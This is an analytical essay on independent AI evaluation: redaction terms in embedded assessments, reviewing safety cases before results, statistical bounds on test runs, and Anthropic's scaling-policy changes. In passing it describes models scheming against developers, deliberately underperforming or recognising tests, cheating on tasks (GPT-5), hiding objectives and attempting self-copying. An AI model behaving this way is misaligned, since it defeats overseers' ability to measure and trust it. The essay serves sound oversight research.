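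OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement in detail, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

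| Arrangement | What the company may keep out of the report | What the company may not do |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter's proposal | Material that would endanger intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Control the findings, or drag out the redaction process |
| Anthropic and METR | Material covered by narrow redactions | Veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion; what staff have told Apollo, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable; stop Apollo from explaining how redactions affect its conclusions |
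| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Stop Transluce from telling readers that the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms look closest to the letter's, though much depends on how narrow its redactions turn out to be. OpenAI's power to remove "non-public information" is very broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo's rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable helps, but OpenAI could still object to the evidence behind it on other grounds, which would leave readers with a conclusion they couldn't check.

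The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. If a company's internal models are more capable than the ones it sells, they may also be more dangerous. Transluce can't include its findings about internal models in its public report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee.

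OpenAI can also restrict assessors' access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees who wanted to report a problem quietly. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

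Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms break a promise of employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is the least like an independent assessor. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is a point in favour of its independence, but a possible sale is the kind of conflict of interest that the letter's signatories wanted evaluators to disclose.

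Delays are easier to justify than redactions. If an evaluator finds a way to defeat a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help criminals. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce therefore promises developers advance notice of security flaws that have a feasible technical fix, and it treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. AEF-1, the Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, requires them to have such a policy.

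*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which would give companies time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a flaw that outsiders could exploit. It makes much less sense for a finding that a company's safety tests were too weak to support its claims, because nobody can use that finding in an attack and customers may want to know it immediately. A contract should at least set a maximum delay in days. If the delay lasts until the company has fixed the problem, a slow repair can postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

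### How these promises compare with a journal's

A journal's in-principle acceptance holds whatever the result, and its editors have no product that depends on that result. An AI company that hosts evaluators promises much less. It agrees not to block a report, or not to cut it for certain reasons, and a bad finding would hurt the company itself.

Evaluators' commitments are also looser. Apollo has committed itself more than most, because it announced two reports before starting work and named the claims it will assess, so anyone can notice if a report or a claim is missing. But no referee has published a judgement of Apollo's methods, and its announcement doesn't specify what evidence would count against each claim. Apollo could therefore keep its promise to publish and still choose its tests after seeing early results. This freedom is partly deliberate, since an embedded evaluator is supposed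 to follow up unexpected leads. Evaluators could keep it and still register a plan for the questions they know about in advance.

Either side can break these agreements. An editor might refuse a finished registered report because its result is dull, but the authors could cite their written acceptance in a complaint or take the paper to another journal. An evaluator has fewer options. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board committee, but it can't test the same unreleased model elsewhere.

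Readers would be unable to tell a censored report from a complete one unless the evaluator had the right to describe its own working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will similarly report which access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it.

An earlier case shows what this right can and can't do. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss and reported that OpenAI had adopted 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 that METR considered most urgent. METR had recommended that OpenAI state clear criteria for its capability thresholds, and its original text compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR complied, told readers what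 it had removed, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

Readers therefore know that a comparison is missing and roughly what it covered. But stage 2 reviewers check a registered report by comparing an early version with the final one, so OpenAI's objection removed the kind of evidence that outcome-blind review depends on. Any company that wants its test plans to count as commitments will have to let evaluators quote them.

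METR took a similar approach with secret evidence when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version, and it tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on private information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies approved what METR could disclose from their non-public information.

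A right to describe redactions would not expose an evaluator that softens its own report to stay on good terms with the company, because the company would not have requested any redactions. A second evaluator working on the same question would give some protection, and the letter's signatories want companies to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has brought in four organisations, but they are mostly studying different questions.

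A fixed schedule would also help. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A report would then be due whatever the findings, as with a registered report, and readers would notice a missing one even if nobody complained. The evaluator could also deposit the complete report with a regulator before the company sees it. The company could still ask for cuts to the public version, but it would know that the regulator could read what it had removed.

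## Safety cases reviewed before and after the tests

Embedded evaluators can find out whether a company ran its tests properly. Someone still has to judge the company's safety case, which is its argument that those tests show the model is safe.

### The parts that do not depend on a score

Engineers usually divide a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the pathogen test described earlier, the claim might be that the model would not give a novice meaningful help in producing a dangerous pathogen, and the evidence is the score of 12%. The argument assumes that novices are the people to worry about and that knowledge is what they lack. It also assumes that the 200 questions cover this knowledge, that a model scoring below 50% would be of little use, and that the testers saw the best the model could do.

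None of those steps depends on the 12% score. If the questions leave out the hardest stage of the work, neither a score of 12% nor one of 2% would support the claim. A reviewer can therefore examine most of the case before anyone runs the test.

| Part of the case | What a reviewer can ask beforehand | What only the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who or what might cause harm, and how) | Why does it leave out trained biologists? | A kind of misuse that nobody foresaw |
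| Choice of tests | Do the questions cover every step a novice would find hard? | Whether a model known to have the knowledge scores well |
| Elicitation | Why one attempt, and why no search tools? | Whether the model refused or held back |
| Pass mark | Why 50%, and how sure must the company be that the model is below it? | Whether the model is below it |
| Refutation | Which result would make the company give up its claim? | Whether that result occurred |

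If a company has no answer in the last row because it would believe the model was safe whatever the test found, then the test is not one of its reasons for that belief, even if the model scores well.

### How many clean runs are enough

The pass mark is the easiest part to check in advance, because some of the checking is arithmetic. Suppose a company claims that its model completes a dangerous task in fewer than 5% of attempts. Its testers plan to run the task 30 times and hope to see no successes.

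If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 30 clean runs the bound is 9.5%, so even a perfect result could not support the claim. After 60 it is 4.9%, just low enough to support it. At least 59 clean runs are needed, and nuclear engineers often run 59 computer simulations of a reactor accident for the same reason. A reviewer can tell the company this before the first run.

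A single success in 60 runs raises the bound to 7.7%. The company would need 93 runs with only one success to get back below 5%. It might run 60 and add 33 more only if it sees one success, but that gives the model a second chance to pass. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The company should therefore specify in the plan whether testers may add runs, and adjust the pass mark if they may.

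The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 60 runs consist of ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the testers have only six independent observations and the bound rises to 39%. The bound after 60 clean runs also roughly doubles if the grader overlooks half of the successes.

A reviewer should also ask whether 5% is a sensible limit. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, someone who can try the task 50 times and can tell when it has worked has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 runs with no successes, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

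### Why weak tests favour the developer

A drug company that runs a small trial mostly hurts itself, since the trial may miss a real benefit and the drug may not get approved. But a small test helps a company making an inability claim, since the test may miss a real capability. The next table shows what happens to a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts, twice the company's limit.

| Runs | Chance that this model never succeeds | Upper bound if it never succeeds |
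|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4.9% |

If the company only has to report that it saw no successes, it does best with ten runs. Requiring the upper bound to be below 5% gives the company a reason to run a large test, because ten runs can never pass.

No such formula exists for elicitation. If the model had no search tools in its 60 clean runs, the bound of 4.9% doesn't cover what it might do with them. Runs in which a model behaves well and recognises that it is being tested are similarly uninformative about its behaviour outside tests. If it recognises 48 of the 60 runs as tests, only the other 12 are informative, and the bound on its behaviour outside tests is 22%. Reviewers with limited time should probably spend most of it on these weaknesses, because a company can easily calculate how many runs it needs.

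Good evaluators admit when their tests are too weak. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, so METR reported that it could not set a limit this way and would need harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. A company with a commercial interest in the model could have cited the tasks it failed as evidence of inability.

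### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Engineers in other industries were arguing about biased safety cases long before AI companies wrote any. The best-known critic is Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will be subject to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, because they are then more likely to notice the dangers.

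Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research indicating that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), other critics complain that safety cases express uncertainty poorly. A bound like 4.9% at least partly addresses that complaint.

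The critics' main example is the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, although the fleet had been averaging about 40 leaks a year.

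Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is close to outcome bias, since the good record made the analysis seem like a formality, much as a score of 12% makes the missing search tools seem unimportant. A reviewer who had seen the drawings but not the safety record might well have asked why a pipe full of very hot air ran past a fuel tank. But hiding the aircraft's whole history would also have hidden the 40 leaks a year, which were the best evidence of danger. It would have been better to give the reviewer the fault records but leave out the fact that no fault had yet caused a disaster.

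MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It somewhat overstates the safety case's role by calling it a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave thought preparing the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaw. He wanted to keep the practice but make the documents shorter and more practical, and call them risk cases.

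### What defenders reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, engineers who work on safety cases, argue that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection.

Other defenders doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternatives. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae passed on another of Leveson's worries, that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts its writers' way of thinking and stops acting as an adversary. Peter Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, in that case, the same bias did not badly affect civil aviation, where regulators let some specialists, many of them employed by the manufacturers, approve designs on their behalf. *Contextualizing & Confirmation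 Bias*, a post on the same list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. Its author sees no systematic bias in how assessors handle it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish safety cases, but it doesn't show that reviewers are unbiased. Both systems might be biased, and an experienced assessor may not notice a bias that all assessors share. The anaesthetists described earlier were experienced too. Both sides argue mainly from cases they know. An experiment could instead give assessors the same safety case with different test results and compare their opinions of the argument.

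The most useful reply is to change the method so that authors search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might fail to support it. In the pathogen case, one defeater is that the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Another is that novices could look up the missing facts elsewhere and need the model only for advice when something goes wrong. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the defeaters and become more confident only as they rule them out. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, authors also search for defeaters and record how they dealt with them.

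An author can still list only the defeaters that are easy to answer, so someone else should write the list, preferably before the results arrive. Writing it would also give a blind reviewer a reason to look hard for faults, a reason Mahoney's blind referees seem to have lacked.

### How nuclear regulators divide the review

Nuclear regulators have judged designs before seeing results for decades, because it is very expensive to discover a design fault after pouring the concrete.

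In the traditional American procedure, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit and a final one to get an operating licence. Under a newer procedure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant both permissions at once, before construction. The licence includes a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing, and the operator may not load fuel until the commission finds that the plant meets every criterion. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which received this finding in 2022, had to meet nearly 400.

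In Britain, the regulator can assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. It gave interim acceptance to the design for Hinkley Point C in December 2011, with a list of 31 unresolved issues, and full acceptance a year later. Builders started pouring the base of the first reactor in 2018. The operator must produce further safety cases before starting the reactor.

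An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way. The first review would cover the five parts in the table above, and the second would check the results against the criteria from the first. As in the nuclear procedure, passing the first review would not guarantee permission to proceed.

But engineers design a reactor to have certain properties, so the criteria can state what the finished plant should do. Developers find out how well a language model can plan a pathogen's production only after training it, so an AI test plan is more likely to leave out something important. A nuclear regulator can also take a year to review a design because construction takes a decade, while an AI company may change its model several times during a review. The first stage would therefore have to cover a test plan that the company can use on several models, with a short review whenever it changes the plan.

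### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly proposes regulation that would require developers to state and justify each assumption behind their evaluations. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the threat model is comprehensive, that the test tasks are valid proxies for the real danger, and that the testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities. Developers who use tests to forecast the abilities of future models would have to justify further assumptions.

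Reviewing a safety case before the tests lets reviewers object to a poor proxy task without knowing the model's score. A company can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so it tests a safer task and assumes that a model that fails at this task would also fail at the real one. A multiple-choice exam, for example, might be a good test of a model's knowledge but a bad test of whether it can help someone through a failed experiment.

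Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the assumptions lack adequate justification. If they are right about the assumptions, their rule might well require regulators to stop work on the most advanced models now, whatever the tests found. Someone who thinks an unproven danger should not be enough to halt development will reject this rule, but can still accept the requirement to declare assumptions. Blind review cannot settle this disagreement, which is about who should bear the burden of proof.

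METR tried a voluntary version when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. It also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases in which the model had cheated. METR could have used the checklist before the tests, because whether a company's answers are satisfactory doesn't depend on how well the model did. It had to rely on OpenAI to answer truthfully, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

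### Claims that an evaluator can try to refute

Apollo Research would have embedded evaluators start from the developer's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify those claims, and draws on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

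1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

A reviewer could prepare for each of these before any results exist. The fourth is the easiest to test, because evaluators can plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the company's monitors catch, and the plan can set a minimum. The second requires defining "strong" in advance, or the company can call any test strong once the model has passed it.

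One confirmed case would refute the third claim, but no amount of monitoring can prove it. Suppose staff have used a model in 10 million sessions, and evaluators read a random 30,000 of them and find no attempted subversion. The upper bound is 3/30,000, or 0.01%, so the model could still have attempted subversion in as many as 1,000 sessions. The company would do better to claim that the rate is below a specific figure.

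The pilot that Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November 2026 covers the same four areas, but as questions to examine, such as whether training encourages subversion. This is more modest than testing a developer's claim, and perhaps more realistic in four months.

### Whether auditing has come too early

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks auditing is valuable but doubts that there is enough to audit, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

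Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risks, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge the evidence for themselves. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from one too friendly to the company.

A serious objection to reviewing a safety case in advance is that reviewers need a precise claim and an accepted measure, and companies forced to choose a measure too early could get stuck with a bad one. A bad measure is easy to choose, as when Gringras registered questions about sycophancy that turned out to measure something else. An investigator following up a strange incident also can't know beforehand which evidence will matter.

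The objection is much weaker for claims that a model is unable to do something. Testers already know how to count successes at a defined task and calculate an upper bound on the success rate, even if they disagree about elicitation. A reviewer can also quickly find out whether a claim is too vague, without seeing any results, by asking the company to write down what would refute it. If the company can't, the right next step is probably an open investigation of the kind Cotra wants.

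### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the closest thing to safety cases that a large AI company regularly publishes. In each review below, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of catastrophic risk but had reservations about something else.

The first concerned Anthropic's claim, in February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A reviewer could have raised all these objections from a draft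 of the questionnaire. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Nobody could have seen that error beforehand, but a plan could have said how to treat missing answers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This later evidence helped in judging the risk but did not improve the survey.

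The October review examined a more elaborate argument, made in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August. The report makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims are that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, but said the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

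Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

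It may seem odd to accept a conclusion after rejecting so much of the argument, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards, and that these are independent. An optimist and a sceptic agree on the first probability and disagree on the others:

- Optimist: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25%
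- Sceptic: 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 2%

Both might call the risk low. If the next model is much more capable, and the first probability rises from 0.05 to 0.80, the optimist's estimate becomes 4% and the sceptic's 32%. The faults in the argument made little difference while the models were weak, but they could matter a great deal for the next model. Anyone who takes METR's agreement as approval of the whole safety case will miss this.

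A review before the results could have changed some of this. The most important improvement would have been a check on whether Anthropic's methods can detect misalignment at all. Anthropic ran a similar check in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. A reviewer could have asked for a similar exercise with the methods in the risk report, and for a minimum success rate. That would have given a measured success rate against which to judge METR's doubt about detecting a higher risk.

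The reviewer could also have asked Anthropic to define its terms. The report uses "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a claim that something is somewhat unlikely is hard to refute. If Anthropic had said beforehand which findings would separate a low risk from a very low one, readers could have told whether the change in its rating followed from the evidence. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Claude could have reviewed the plan blind as well, although it is not a neutral judge of whether Claude is safe.

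But a blind review could not have reached METR's main conclusion, because it depends on the models' limited abilities, which are a result. It also could not have exposed the weak monitoring, which Jurkovic and colleagues inferred from particular examples. METR's reviewers needed to see the evidence and to be free to criticise the methods afterwards.

In November METR published its third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much more access to Anthropic's private data than before. The review agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer who saw that threshold before the tests could have asked Anthropic what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

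## Deployment decisions and the rules set before the results

A threshold matters only if the company acts when a model crosses it. Most large AI developers have published frameworks that set out what they will do, in effect trying to choose a decision rule before they see the results. Because the frameworks and many of the later decisions are public, outsiders can check whether the companies followed their rules.

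The record is small, though. It is mainly a few decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody knows what either company would have done without a rule. It can show where a rule left room for discretion and how the company used that discretion, but it can't establish that frameworks make releases safer. Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes to its rules, which makes its changes the easiest to follow, so it may look less steady than a company that changes its rules quietly.

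### From a score to a decision

A framework has four parts. The threshold is the ability that worries the company, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen. The test is how staff check for that ability. The trigger is the result that obliges the company to act, which was a score of 50% in the imaginary pathogen test. The safeguard is what the company must then do, such as blocking dangerous questions or protecting the model's weights against theft.

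People can also interpret, waive or change the rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold. If the required safeguards weren't ready, they could approve interim measures that provided the same level of assurance. They also resolved ambiguities in the policy. Only the board of directors could approve changes to the policy, and it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it might lower the required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

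The people who applied the rule could therefore also interpret it. A reviewer who reads a framework before seeing the results should examine the exceptions as closely as the thresholds.

### A warning line with a second test

Anthropic (2023) designed the warning tests in its first policy to go off before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin between those two points, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Staff would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two rounds.

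If a model triggered a test before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. The company could then conclude that the test had been "overly conservative", construct new tests, update the policy with the board's approval, and resume training.

An Anthropic employee described the arrangement more loosely in the discussion below *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* (2024). The company called its early warnings yellow lines and the real thresholds red lines. After a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause until it had either better safeguards or "new tests which demonstrate that the model is below the red line". Ideally, the employee added, the company would keep updating the yellow-line tests to stay ahead of its models until the safeguards were ready.

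A second look is reasonable in itself, because a test designed to go off early will produce false alarms. In the employee's example, a yellow-line test of whether a model can copy itself and survive online might not require it to register a misspelt web domain. If the model passed, staff could add that step back and see whether it still succeeded.

But the rule did not fix the second test beforehand or limit the number of tries. Suppose a model really is over the red line, and each new test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If staff can keep designing tests until one clears the model, its chance of getting through is

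- with one new test: 20%
- with up to three: 1 − 0.8³ = 49%
- with up to five: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

These figures assume that the tests fail independently. Tests by one team probably share some weaknesses, which would lower the later figures. But a team that has just watched the model pass one test knows how to make the next one harder.

The 2023 policy already allowed a better approach, in which a thorough test follows only if the model does well on a simple one. If staff write both tests before running either, the company gets one extra chance, and a reviewer can judge beforehand whether the second test is fair.

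### Claude Opus 4

By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, its rule was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could show that the model was far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

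Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company reached its decision. Staff tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Their report included every snapshot's scores, and a separate team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Because staff reported every score, testing more snapshots made a worrying score more likely to reach the decision-makers, whereas a researcher who reports only the best of several tries hides the bad ones.

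Opus 4 did substantially better than earlier models on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so on 22 May it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed at the existing level.

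Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) repeats that the company still did not know whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. The burden of proof affected the decision, because under a rule that required action only after a model had clearly crossed the threshold, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to keep the old safeguards.

The case is weaker evidence that Anthropic would follow the rule when doing so required a large sacrifice. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic said it had started work on them early so they would be ready before it needed them. Applying the rule therefore did not require a long pause. Perhaps the safeguards were ready because the rule existed, which would count in its favour, but one release isn't enough to establish that. The policy also never defined "sufficiently far", so a less cautious pair of executives might have read the same scores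 differently.

### A change to the standard eight days earlier

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all employees working for a foreign government, as well as what it called sophisticated insiders, who had standing access to systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop these people from stealing the model.

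Anthropic described the revision as minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. Its main worry about weapons was that many users might get access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights. Critics replied that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute to meet it, and that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered.

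The explanation may well be right. It doesn't rely on Opus 4's test results, so a security expert could have assessed it without knowing them. But by 14 May Anthropic almost certainly knew roughly how capable the model was and how far its defences had progressed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the change because of the argument or because its defences fell short. The same change six months earlier would have aroused much less suspicion. Drug researchers create the same doubt when they replace a registered outcome after seeing the data, although Anthropic at least disclosed its change.

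Another complaint about the release is less convincing. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), an article from the news outlet Obsolete, pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The May 2025 policy did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards, but it did describe the abilities that would require them. Anthropic had also publicly dropped the 2023 promise on 31 March, more than seven weeks before the release. The company argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

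### What later versions kept and dropped

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times between September 2023 and July 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 differs from the original in every part of the decision rule.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The board approves warning tests in advance | Staff choose tests and argue that the model is far enough below the threshold | Staff choose tests and publish a risk report every three to six months |
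| Trigger | The model passes a warning test | Staff cannot show that the model is far enough below | Anthropic determines that a model has crossed a threshold |
| Consequence | Pause until the next level of safeguards is in place | Apply ASL-3 or equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model | Follow Anthropic's own plan, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Danger from rivals' models | Does not make danger from Anthropic's acceptable | May justify lower safeguards | A main reason for not promising to act alone |

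The October 2024 change to the tests removed the step closest to outcome-blind review. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Both points are fair, but when staff choose the tests as they go, nobody has to object to a weak test before it produces a reassuring result, and a weak test of a dangerous ability tends to favour the developer.

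Anthropic (2026) also publicly reports four lapses under the first policy. Staff finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk. It was more open than the psychologists who departed from their preregistered plans without saying so. But in three of the four cases, the new policy relaxed or removed the requirement that staff had missed. Some of these changes were sensible, because the three-month deadline had led teams to test often rather than develop better methods.

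The same revision changed the response to a model that showed signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks testing this would have required ASL-3. From October 2024, the same result would only prompt further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought this level of ability needed stronger safeguards. A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy* (2024) asked why a worrying ability no longer triggered ASL-3, and complained that the red lines had become more ambiguous.

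Anthropic had not reported a model over that line when it relaxed the rule, but it had some reason to expect that the rule would soon become inconvenient. After testing Claude 3 Opus earlier in 2024, staff informally estimated a chance of about 30% that three more months of better elicitation would take the model past the warning line for autonomy. One of the forecasters cautioned that the estimate allowed for changes to the line itself. Relaxing the rule at that point was less suspicious than changing it after a bad score, but the decision was not outcome-blind.

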